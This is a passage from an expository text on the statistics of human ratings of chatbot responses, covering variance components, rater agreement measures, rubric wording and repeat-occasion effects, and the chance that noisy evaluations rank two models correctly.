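Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, analysed six older sets of human ratings of machine-written text, including summaries and translations. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much each model's scores varied from item to item, beyond any difficulty the models shared. This variation had a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.19 for 18 of the 20 models and baselines. The model effects they list are much smaller, at most 0.06 from the grand mean. Shared difficulty also varied little between items, with a standard deviation of at most 0.07, perhaps because few writing tasks are hard for every model.

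On a 5-point scale, an interaction in the middle of that range would have a standard deviation of about half a point. With 50 items, the difference between two models' mean scores would then have a standard error of about 0.10 points, even with perfect raters. That error is small if one model is clearly better, but it matters for models that score within 0.1 or 0.2 points of each other.

The emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat suggests a smaller interaction. They don't report the model × item variance, but their other figures imply about 0.09 squared points on a 5-point scale, slightly more than the 0.07 for model × rater. The model × item variance still affected the ranking much less. Averaged over 290 sentences, it contributed 0.0003 to relative error, while the model × rater variance, averaged over only three raters, contributed about 0.02.

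Sadab and Sakhawat also say that the choice of sentence mattered more than twenty times as much as the choice of model. That comparison uses the main effect of sentences, which does not affect how the models rank.

### Different responses to the same prompt

In the table of four messages, model A scored 1.8 for its response to the delusion. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message could have produced a different response. If three more attempts scored 1.7, 1.9 and 1.8, A would clearly handle this message badly. If they scored 4.3, 4.1 and 4.4, the first response was unusually poor for A. Having more raters score the first response would not show which is the case, because it would only give a more precise score for that one response.

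Writing $\sigma^2_s$ for the variance between a model's own responses to one item, and $n_s$ for the number of responses per item, the two sources together contribute

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_s}{n_i n_s}$$

to relative error. With one response per item, this becomes $(\sigma^2_{mi} + \sigma^2_s)/n_i$, and a G study can estimate only the sum. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem for questions with right and wrong answers, where a single attempt cannot distinguish a model's particular strength on one question from a lucky guess.

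To separate the two variances, the evaluator sends each item to each model at least twice and gives every response its own identifier. At least two raters then score every response, and the analyst adds one term to the mixed-effects equation:

```
(1 | model:item:response)
```

If raters agree that one of a model's two responses to an item is better, the difference counts as response variance. If both responses are worse than the model's general level and the item's difficulty would predict, the shortfall counts as model × item interaction. With only one rater per response, response variance could not be separated from the residual. A quick check by hand is to take half the average squared difference between the two responses' mean ratings, which estimates the response variance plus any rater noise left in the means.

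Merging the two variances is harmless for an evaluator who will always use new items and one response per item, because only their sum matters. They need to be separated when the items are fixed, as when a regulator tests every chatbot on the same 50 crises and cares about no others. A model's lasting weakness on one of those crises is then part of what the regulator wants to measure, but an unlucky response is still error. If 0.15 of the 0.40 in the invented evaluation is response variance, it contributes 0.15 / 50, or 0.003, to the error variance.

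The distinction also matters for safety. If a model gives ten responses to an item, nine rated 4.5 and one rated 1, the average is 4.15, which looks respectable even though one user in ten gets a terrible response. Sampling only one response per item would usually miss this. For ranking models, however, adding items generally helps more than repeating responses, because each new item helps average out both the variance between items and the variance between responses.

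Studies with human raters often collect only one response per item because people have to read and score every extra one. Sadab and Sakhawat kept one set of emojis per sentence from each model, so the 0.09 above partly reflects chance. Sterna and colleagues ran the script once with each model, and each response could depend on what the model had already written. An unusual remark on day 5 might have changed everything after it, so an evaluator would have to rerun whole conversations rather than single messages. The four raters' combined judgements were highly reliable, with an ICC(2,k) of 0.948, but that figure does not show whether GPT-5.1 Thinking would change its framing on day 14 again. Sterna and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the conversations they observed.

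Repeated runs are easier to collect when computers do the scoring, as in many tests of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses such runs to separate differences between agent configurations from differences between runs of the same configuration, and estimates how many runs of a task would give a reliability of 0.8. An agent's advantage may also depend on its scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) includes this interaction between agent and scaffold as well as the one between agent and task.

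### How the spread of items affects agreement

The choice of items also affects how reliable the raters appear. The ICC falls when the responses are similar, even if the raters are as precise as before. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The next table illustrates it with invented variances.

| Real variance between responses | Rater noise | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
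| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Krippendorff's alpha behaves in the same way. For the recognition stage, Sterna and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.761 across all 449 responses. When they calculated it for each model separately, it was highest, at 0.84, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which moved from stage 1 to stage 4 during the conversation. It was slightly negative for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose median rating never left stage 1, even though the raters agreed on these four models more than on any others.

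For example, suppose four raters score 30 responses, and all 120 scores are 1 except for two 2s, given to different responses. Pairs of raters then agree 96.7% of the time. But randomly shuffled scores would also match 96.7% of the time, because almost all of them are 1s. Alpha measures only agreement beyond that level, so it is about −0.01. It is this low because the responses barely differ, so it isn't evidence that the raters are poor.

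Adding some very easy and some very hard items can therefore raise the ICC without improving the ranking. In the invented evaluation, tripling the item variance from 0.50 to 1.50 raises the ICC(2,1) for responses from 0.44 to 0.61. The generalizability coefficient for models stays at 0.68 because item difficulty cancels out. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* avoids this inflation by subtracting each task's average score before combining tasks. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between tasks would count as differences between agents.

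The spread of the models has a similar effect on the generalizability coefficient. Adding a few old, weak chatbots to the invented evaluation might raise the model variance from 0.10 to 0.40 and the coefficient from 0.68 to 0.89, but the two best models would be no easier to tell apart. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns about a related case, in which the best models do well on every item. The items then no longer separate those models, even though the overall coefficient may still be high.

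### When experts agree 85% of the time and kappa is 0.12

Most responses from a good chatbot are acceptable, so yes/no ratings of appropriateness often fall mostly into one category. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where 45 scientists judged criticisms that human peer reviewers and three AI models had made of research papers. One question was whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently.

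The table gives two chance-corrected measures of agreement, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1. The last two rows are calculated from the researchers' figures, assuming that first and second experts rejected criticisms equally often.

| | Human-written criticisms | AI-written criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Number judged twice | 568 | 340 |
| Experts agreed | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |
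| Gwet's AC1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Both experts accepted | about 83% | about 80% |
| Both experts rejected | about 2% | about 7% |

Each expert accepted about 90% of the human-written criticisms. Two people who each accept 90% at random will agree about 83% of the time, so the observed agreement of 84.7% is only slightly above chance, and kappa is low even though agreement is high. Kim and colleagues call this the kappa paradox and rely mainly on AC1, which uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one category dominates, about 17% here.

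When one expert rejected a human-written criticism, the other also rejected it only about one time in five, compared with more than half the time for AI-written criticisms. The experts disagreed about equally often in the two groups (15.3% and 12.4%), so the low kappa probably doesn't mean they were much more careless with the human-written ones. The AI reviews seem to have contained more mistakes that both experts could recognise.

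Which figure matters depends on the evaluator's goal. The experts' judgements may be good enough for estimating what share of criticisms are sound, since individual disagreements partly average out, but a single expert's verdict is a poor guide for finding and removing the unsound ones. A safety team looking for a chatbot's few unacceptable responses also needs to identify individual items, and a high percentage of agreement could give it false confidence.

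AI judges produce the same pattern. In the safety test analysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the judges rated responses safe 94% of the time and were unanimous about most of them. A few borderline responses produced most of the disagreement. An evaluator who tested only borderline cases, or only the high-risk messages that psychiatrists also disagree about most, would get quite different agreement figures from the same judges. Agreement figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the responses in each vary to a similar degree. Readers can check this if researchers publish the full distribution of scores.

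## Rubric wordings and repeat occasions

Most studies of human ratings use a single version of the rubric and collect each score once. Wording and occasion are then hidden facets. They affect the scores, but without a second wording or a second session nobody can measure how much. In the invented evaluation from earlier sections, the model × wording variance was 0.02 and the model × occasion variance was 0.005. Extra raters and items reduce neither. As the other errors shrink towards zero, the generalizability coefficient rises towards

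$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \sigma^2_{mw} + \sigma^2_{mo}} = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.02 + 0.005} = 0.80$$

and never passes it.

The evaluator would not notice this ceiling, because the analysis would overestimate the model variance as 0.125 instead of 0.10. The next table compares the actual coefficient with the one the evaluator would calculate.

| Raters | Items | Actual coefficient | Coefficient from the study's own data |
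|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A very large study would look almost perfectly reliable, even though a fifth of the variance between the models' averages came from the choice of rubric and day. In this example, most of the gap below perfect reliability comes from the wording. The ceiling on reliability would be 0.95 without the model × wording variance and 0.83 without the model × occasion variance. The ceiling is lower when models are judged against a pass mark. The dependability coefficient then can't rise above 0.51, because a wording or session that makes raters stricter towards every model also counts as error.

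These variances are invented, and a real evaluation could have a higher or lower ceiling. The ceiling for rankings would be 0.91 if the model × wording variance were 0.005, and 0.65 if it were 0.05. There is little evidence about the real size of these effects, and less for occasions than for wordings.

### One task in five versions

Survey researchers have long known that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether something similar happens when people label text for AI systems. They asked 917 people in the United States which tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, and randomly assigned each person one of five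 versions of the task. All five versions used the same definitions and examples and differed only in the arrangement and order of the questions. In each version, three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets.

| Version | Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
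| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Both rates varied by about seven percentage points, and both were lowest when the two categories appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suggest that people may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the categories side by side made people treat them as alternatives. They also suspect fatigue in versions D and E, where people went through their 50 tweets twice. People used each category less when it came in the second round, but the experiment can't separate fatigue from the effect of order.

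Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same ratings in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*. Across the five versions, the rates had a standard deviation of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. That made the variance of an estimated rate 13 to 15 times what sampling tweets alone would produce. Each version had its own panel of about 180 people, so some of the variation comes from differences between panels, but probably not much. If individuals' rates had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), the averages of 180-person panels would have a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

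A version that raises the overall rate changes the ranking of tweets only if it affects some more than others. Kern and colleagues compared the majority label for each tweet between pairs of versions and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures are low, but two panels of three people would also disagree if they used the same version, and the researchers did not measure that disagreement by giving one version to two panels. The layout itself may have mattered. For offensive language, alpha averaged 0.65 in comparisons involving version A and 0.72 in the others, though A's lower overall rate may explain some of that gap.

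The experiment can't measure model × wording variance, because people wrote the tweets, but it suggests how such an interaction could arise. If raters who see both categories on one screen tend to tick only one, a chatbot whose worst responses are both hateful and offensive would lose half its bad marks, while a chatbot whose bad responses are only offensive would keep all of its bad marks. Reiter and colleagues make the general point that using one fixed version for every group protects a comparison only if the version affects every group equally.

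Trying out the wordings on AI judges can't replace this test. Reiter and colleagues also had seven AI models label the 3,000 tweets. Median agreement was 0.91 (Fleiss' kappa) when they repeated the same task with the same model, but 0.76 (Cohen's kappa) when they changed the design of the task, so repeating one version would have overstated how stable the labels were. Asking about both categories together lowered the rate of "offensive" labels by 6.0 points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among the AI models.

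### Three grading scales

The number of points on a scale is another arbitrary feature of a rubric. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students could use fractions on all three, so only the range of numbers changed. The items came from six test sets and included possibly toxic texts, choices in moral dilemmas, chatbot answers to open-ended questions, and summaries.

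The ICC for the mean of the 12 students was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. These correspond to ICCs of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 for a single student's scores. Averaging over so many people makes the differences between the scales look much smaller.

The scale with the highest agreement depended on the task. For moral choices the three scales were nearly equal, at 0.947 to 0.949. For open-ended answers the 0–5 scale had the highest agreement (0.899) and 0–100 the lowest (0.862), but for summaries 0–100 had the highest (0.963) and 0–5 the lowest (0.930). The dip on the 0–10 scale came almost entirely from the six men, whose ICC was 0.836 on that scale and about 0.90 on the other two. The six women's ICC stayed between 0.920 and 0.933. One or two unusual raters could have caused the dip, so it isn't a good reason to avoid a 0–10 scale.

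People might agree well with each other on each scale but favour different responses from one scale to the next. Checking this requires comparing the scores that the same people gave the same items on different scales. Li and colleagues report this comparison only for their AI judges. After they converted all the scores to a common range, the average ICC across scales was 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxicity, but 0.74 for open-ended answers. The students' scores would allow the same calculation, since every student used every scale, but it would mix two facets, scale and occasion, because the students used the scales in separate sessions about a week or more apart. Repeating one of the scales in a further session would show how much of the change was due to time.

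### Concrete behaviours and broad scales

Rewriting a rubric can also change how much raters have to interpret. Bentley and colleagues tested an unusually concrete rubric in their study of VERA-MH. They created 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The users followed ten profiles whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation, always one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists.

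The raters filled in a form with 30 items about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when the conversation called for it. The items belong to five dimensions: detecting possible risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, keeping the conversation supportive and respecting the limits of AI. On each dimension, the chatbot's behaviour is rated "best practice", "suboptimal" (flawed but unlikely to hurt anyone) or "high potential for harm", based on the most severe fault. A fourth category, "not relevant", is for conversations in which the user shows no sign of risk.

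The clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). All three rated each dimension of each conversation, which gave 450 sets of three ratings. They all chose the same category in 336 sets, two of the three agreed in 113, and all three differed in one. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists using broad five-point scales had an overall alpha of only 0.147.

The concrete items probably account for some of the difference. Two of the psychiatrists disagreed about whether a good score for boundaries required an explicit disclaimer, and a list of behaviours can settle that kind of question before anyone starts rating. But the two studies differed in almost everything else, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the items.

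| | Psychiatrists with five-point scales | Clinicians with the VERA-MH form |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different orientations | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists with one employer |
| Material | Single replies, most of which the raters considered fairly safe | Whole conversations, with a wide spread of ratings |
| Preparation | 90 minutes of joint practice | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
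| Scores | 1 to 5 on eight factors | Four categories on five dimensions |
| Links between scores | Each factor scored separately | One answer can fill in four others |

Variation in the material alone could explain part of the gap, because chance-corrected agreement is easier to reach when the rated items differ a lot. In the VERA-MH study, 31% of the clinicians' ratings were "best practice", 34% "suboptimal", 24% "high potential for harm" and 12% "not relevant". The clinicians may also have agreed more because they shared an employer and worked under the same policies on risk.

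If a clinician decides that a conversation contains no sign of risk, the form automatically marks the other four dimensions "not relevant", so one shared decision can count as five agreements. Bentley and colleagues therefore recalculated alpha, leaving out those four dimensions for any conversation where at least one rater had triggered this rule. In another check, they treated the categories as ordered from best to worst and left out any dimension that a rater had marked "not relevant". The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, so neither the automatic answers nor the unordered categories explain the high agreement. Differences in raters, material and training are still possible explanations.

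Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, provide some evidence that a concrete procedure can work outside a single workplace. They studied when a chatbot offers comfort in place of the help the user asked for. Raters mentally delete every purely supportive sentence from the response and judge whether what remains would still be a complete answer. Two outside raters, hired through an online platform, applied this test to 191 responses. Their weighted kappa was 0.79 with each other and 0.82 with the researchers' own scores. No one scored the same responses with a vaguer rubric, so we can't tell how much the deletion test improved agreement.

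*Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions* kept the raters and responses the same and varied what the raters were asked. Three evaluators judged chatbot answers about jaw surgery. Their ICC was 0.338 for overall quality and 0.641 for empathy, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.931 for whether the answers were clinically appropriate. An ICC and a kappa aren't directly comparable, and the chatbots differed far more in appropriateness than in overall quality. The median quality score was 4.5 for Gemini and 4 for both Claude and GPT, while one evaluator considered 95% of Gemini's answers appropriate, 65% of Claude's and 20% of GPT's.

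A detailed rubric can also hide disagreement. When raters use a broad scale, each one decides what good boundaries require, and their different decisions show up as variance between raters. If they use a checklist instead, the people who wrote it have already made that decision for all of them. If another team would have written a different checklist, the disagreement becomes variance between rubric wordings, which a study with only one wording can't detect.

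Under the VERA-MH rubric, failing to ask about a user's safety when there are signs of risk counts as highly harmful. GPT-4o judged 90 conversations with the rubric and gave half of them the worst rating for that reason. Other clinicians might consider the omission minor if the chatbot had already given a crisis line number, and a rubric they wrote would favour chatbots that do this. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that different answers to a single item can produce opposite ratings. In 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

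### Which changes of wording are noise

The model × wording variance should come only from rewordings that keep the same concept, such as Kishore's paraphrases. "How clearly does the chatbot state its limits?" and "How clear does the chatbot make its limits?" call for the same judgement, but "Does the chatbot keep to a proper role?" calls for a different one. A chatbot that never mentions its limits might still keep to a proper role, so it could deserve a 2 on the first two questions and a 5 on the third.

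Kern and colleagues changed the task without changing its definitions, and Li and colleagues changed only the range of numbers, so any differences in ratings between their versions would be noise. Raters judge different things on the psychiatrists' scales than on the VERA-MH form, so the gap between 0.147 and 0.77 does not estimate wording noise, even apart from the other differences between the studies.

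It can be hard to tell whether a reworded rubric still describes the same concept. The psychiatrists read a single rubric in two ways, and a small change of phrasing could unintentionally push most raters towards one reading. An evaluator can write down a definition of the concept, then ask several people who haven't seen any scores whether each version fits it. This has to happen before the rating starts, because dropping a version for producing an awkward ranking would leave the error due to wording out of the calculation while it still affected the results.

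The evaluator can measure what remains in two ways. One is to give each version to a separate panel, as Kern and colleagues did, with every rater scoring all the models. This keeps raters from comparing the versions, but the panels will differ in taste. In the invented evaluation, a panel of three adds 0.010 of model × rater variance to its averages, half the 0.02 that the evaluator is trying to detect, so each version needs several raters. The other way is to have the same raters use every version. Their lasting tastes then cancel in the comparison, but they need time between sessions to forget their earlier scores, and whatever changes during that time gets mixed with the effect of the wording.

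### Rating the same responses again

An evaluator can study occasions by asking the same people to rate the same responses with the same rubric at a later date. Chew and colleagues include a term for variation between occasions in their equation for labelling errors, separate from a person's stable tendencies. In their illustration, an annotator labels the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth "true" on one trial and "false" on the next. The annotator's knowledge hasn't changed, so the cause must be something temporary, such as tiredness or distraction.

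To rank models, the evaluator needs to know whether their averages move relative to one another. Here are some invented averages from two sessions.

| | First session | Second session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.1 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| Model B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Model C | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| **Mean** | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

The raters became stricter by 0.2 points on average, which can affect whether a model reaches a pass mark but not how the models rank. The changes also differ between models, with a variance of 0.04. Each change contains the error of two sessions, so the estimated variance for one session is half of this, 0.02. This estimate includes the model × occasion variance and any random noise left in the averages. With three raters, 50 items and the residual variance of 0.60 from earlier sections, that noise is at most 0.004. The estimate is very rough because three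 models give only two independent differences.

A change lowers the ceiling of 0.80 only if it affects all the raters, as when a news story about the company behind model C appears the evening before everyone rates. If one rater has a bad day and rates model C more harshly, the effect averages out over the panel. An evaluator can reduce the effect of shared changes without any repeat ratings by spreading the work over several weeks and mixing all the models' responses in every session.

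Besides a rater's passing mood, memory and the order of the responses can affect whether a second score matches the first. A rater who remembers the first score may repeat it, which makes the ratings look more stable than they are. *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* describes a sensible precaution. Four weeks after the first evaluation of 60 chatbot responses about jaw surgery, the researchers had 20 of them scored again in a new random order, without showing which chatbot had written each one. The new order will itself change some scores, though, because a mediocre response looks better after a terrible one.

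Raters' standards may also change permanently. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) has people label the same texts before and after a long annotation job. Low agreement between the two rounds could mean that the annotators were careless or that they had become better at the task. Events outside the study can also change raters' standards. Clinicians who learn of a death linked to a chatbot may, with good reason, judge the same reply more severely six months later. The evaluator then has to decide whether the old and new standards belong to the same universe of generalization. Two sessions are not enough to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one, but three or more can show whether the scores keep moving in one direction.

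Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for repeat ratings because it doesn't reveal whether all the raters have become stricter together. Bentley and colleagues checked for drift among their six clinicians by calculating alpha as the work went on. It was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. They conclude that agreement did not change meaningfully over time, though they don't know what would have happened without the feedback they gave along the way. Each batch also came from a different chatbot, so the small decline may reflect harder material.

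Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes a way to check a rater's consistency without repeat ratings. Raters compare responses in pairs, and the evaluator looks for contradictions. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Amidei argues that this check is less sensitive to the biases of repeat ratings. It can reveal carelessness within a session, but it can miss a change in taste between sessions, because the rater could be consistent in each one. It therefore can't replace a second occasion for estimating the model × occasion variance.

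### How consistent people are with themselves

Only a few studies report how well people reproduce their own judgements of AI output. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts score an AI agent's answers on four qualities, including completeness and whether the agent kept to its intended scope. Five of the 35 questions were duplicates, so each expert gave 20 scores twice, on scales with three categories. The two scores matched 82% of the time, with an average weighted kappa of 0.69. Granqvist and colleagues don't say how much time passed between the duplicates. If it was as short as an hour, the experts may have matched some scores from memory.

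The average weighted kappa between different experts was 0.59, not much lower than the 0.69 for repeat scores by the same expert. This suggests that much of the disagreement between experts came from each expert's own inconsistency. If so, averaging two scores from each expert would raise agreement between experts, even if their standards did not change. Five duplicated questions are too few to be confident about this.

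In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers judged whether the six chatbots' answers to nine clinical questions about nerve pain from the lower back followed official guidelines. Kappas between each reviewer's earlier and repeated ratings ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, depending on the chatbot, and kappas between the two reviewers ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. For every chatbot except Gemini, both reviewers agreed more with their own earlier ratings than with each other. The differences between chatbots mean little, because there were only nine answers per chatbot and the standard errors for the repeated ratings were as high as 0.17. Judging whether an answer follows a guideline is also more factual than judging whether it is appropriate.

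Outside AI evaluation, self-consistency seems to depend heavily on how much interpretation a task requires. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports how consistently its author labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents that reuse the same phrases. When a phrase recurred weeks or months later, the new part-of-speech labels matched the old ones 99.3% of the time, and the other grammatical decisions matched at least as often. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

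In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) reports a very different result for a more interpretive task. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. The kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had designed them. Many of the changes were small, with the same label starting one segment earlier or later. The labels had no definitions, much like a rating scale whose points are labeled only "poor" and "good".

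Appropriateness ratings probably fall between Latin grammar and Sumerian myths. Checking whether a chatbot gave a crisis number is close to the grammar task, while deciding whether its tone was right for a grieving user is closer to the myths. A form like VERA-MH's might therefore make raters more consistent with themselves as well as with each other, but Bentley and colleagues did not have any clinician rate the same conversation twice.

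*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators agreed less when they labelled a tweet further apart in time. Their kappa was 0.98 when they all labelled it within a minute of one another, and 33 points lower when more than a day separated the first label from the last. These figures compare different people, none of whom labelled the same tweet twice. The long gaps were also concentrated in later batches, when academic pressure led the annotators to spread their work over more days. Fatigue or harder tweets in those batches could explain the lower agreement just as well as the passage of time.

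Hardly any of this evidence concerns appropriateness. The closest is the question of whether the drug-discovery agent kept to its intended scope, where the five experts read the rubric so differently that one marked 1 of 30 answers as falling short and another marked 13. None of these studies estimates a model × occasion variance, so the 0.005 in the invented evaluation is a guess. The back-pain study comes closest to the right design, with six chatbots and two reviewers who rated the answers more than once, but it reports a kappa for each chatbot, which can't show whether the chatbots' averages moved relative to one another.

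## How noise changes the ranking of models

Suppose model A deserves a higher average rating than model B, and its universe score is $d$ points higher. In any one evaluation, the difference between their observed averages is $d$ plus some error. The variance of this error is twice the relative error variance, $\sigma^2(\delta)$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that A comes out ahead is

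$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2(\delta)}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. (Confusingly, the dependability coefficient has the same symbol.)

The invented evaluation with 50 items, three shared raters, one wording and one occasion had a relative error variance of 0.047. If two models truly differ by 0.2 points, the probability that this evaluation ranks them correctly is Φ(0.2 / √0.094) = Φ(0.65) = 0.74. About one such evaluation in four would therefore rank the worse model first. If a second team repeated the study with new items, raters and wording on another day, the two teams would agree on the order only about 62% of the time.

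The formula assumes that the errors are normal, independent between models and equally variable for every model. Normality is reasonable for an average over 50 items, but less so for the error from a single wording. Independence fails if A and B are two versions of one chatbot with the same style, because a rater who dislikes one will probably dislike the other. That shared error partly cancels when the two scores are compared, so the chance of the right order is higher than the formula gives. Equal variability fails when some systems are more sensitive to a change of raters than others. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) recombined different people's judgements of search results in 10,000 ways and found that the order of the search systems was not fully stable. Scores changed most for the smaller language models distilled from larger ones.

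The evaluator also needs the variance components, which are only estimates. If the true relative error were twice the estimated 0.047, the chance would be 0.68. If it were half that estimate, the chance would be 0.82.

The true difference $d$ is also unknown. An observed lead tends to exaggerate it, because noise in the ratings has often raised the leading model's score relative to the other's. If models' universe scores are also normally distributed, the best estimate of $d$ is the observed difference multiplied by the generalizability coefficient, here 0.68. For an observed lead of 0.2 points, the estimated true lead is then about 0.14, and the probability that the order is right is 0.70.

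The same assumption shows what a coefficient means for a typical comparison. For two models drawn at random from the population of models,

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{E\rho^2}$$

| Generalizability coefficient | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 72% |
| 0.68 | 81% |
| 0.80 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 93% |

Even with a coefficient of 0.80, which many researchers would call good, about one pair of models in seven is ranked in the wrong order. Most of those pairs are close in quality, so the mistakes may not matter much to a buyer, but they matter to a company that announces it has overtaken a rival.

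### How each source reverses two models

The next table lists the sources of error in the invented evaluation, again for a true difference of 0.2 points. The third column gives the chance of putting two models in the right order if that source were the only error. The last column gives the chance when all the errors are present but each model has its own set of items, raters, wordings or occasions, so that the general effects of that facet no longer cancel. The baseline chance is 0.74.

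| Source | How it can put the worse model first | Chance if this were the only error | Chance if each model has its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | The sample happens to contain more of the situations that suit the worse model | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Raters | The panel happens to like the worse model's style | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Wording | The rubric rewards something the worse model does often, such as adding disclaimers | 0.84 | 0.68 |
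| Occasion | Something that day turns the raters against the better model | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Residual | Slips and one-off reactions happen to favour the worse model | 0.99 | – |

When the models share everything, including raters and items, wording adds the most noise to the ranking because the study uses only one version. In the last column, giving each model a separate panel of raters is the worst choice, because raters vary a lot in general severity and averaging over three people removes little of that variation. Giving each model separate items adds much less noise, even though items vary more in difficulty than raters do in severity, because each model still answers 50 items.

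When two models' scores come from different published studies, the scores differ on all the facets at once. Every effect that the scores would have shared within one study then counts as error, and the chance of ranking the two models correctly drops to 0.62.

### When each model has its own raters

In the invented evaluation, separate panels raise relative error from 0.047 to 0.149 and lower the generalizability coefficient from 0.68 to 0.40, because the raters' severity no longer cancels. The chance of the right order falls at every true difference:

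| True difference | Same three raters | Separate panels of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

Two models must differ by about half a point to have a 95% chance of being ranked correctly when the same raters score both, and by 0.9 points when different raters score each.

ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, explain that analysis cannot repair this, because such data can't separate a rater's severity from that rater's reaction to the rated object. In *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, 299 students in clinical settings each had three raters of their own, who each rated the student twice. Variation between a student's raters made up well over half of the total variance, and real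 differences between students about a quarter. The published components give a coefficient of only 0.52 for the average of a student's six ratings.

When a company follows one AI agent over time, a change of reviewer could also easily be mistaken for a change in the agent's performance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses human reviewers' scores for an agent whose work arrived in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance between cases, and adding the reviewers' identities raised this to 16.2%. The reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video had frozen.

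The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers and keeping at least one reviewer across all the batches. Partial overlap helps because a shared rater's severity cancels when two models are compared. If two models have $k$ raters each and share $c$ of them, severity adds $\sigma^2_r (k-c)/k^2$ to relative error. In the invented example, the chance of the right order is 0.64 with no shared raters, 0.66 with one, 0.69 with two and 0.74 with all three. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* proposes a reliability coefficient that works for any amount of overlap. Overlap also lets evaluators correct scores for severity.

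### From pairs to whole rankings

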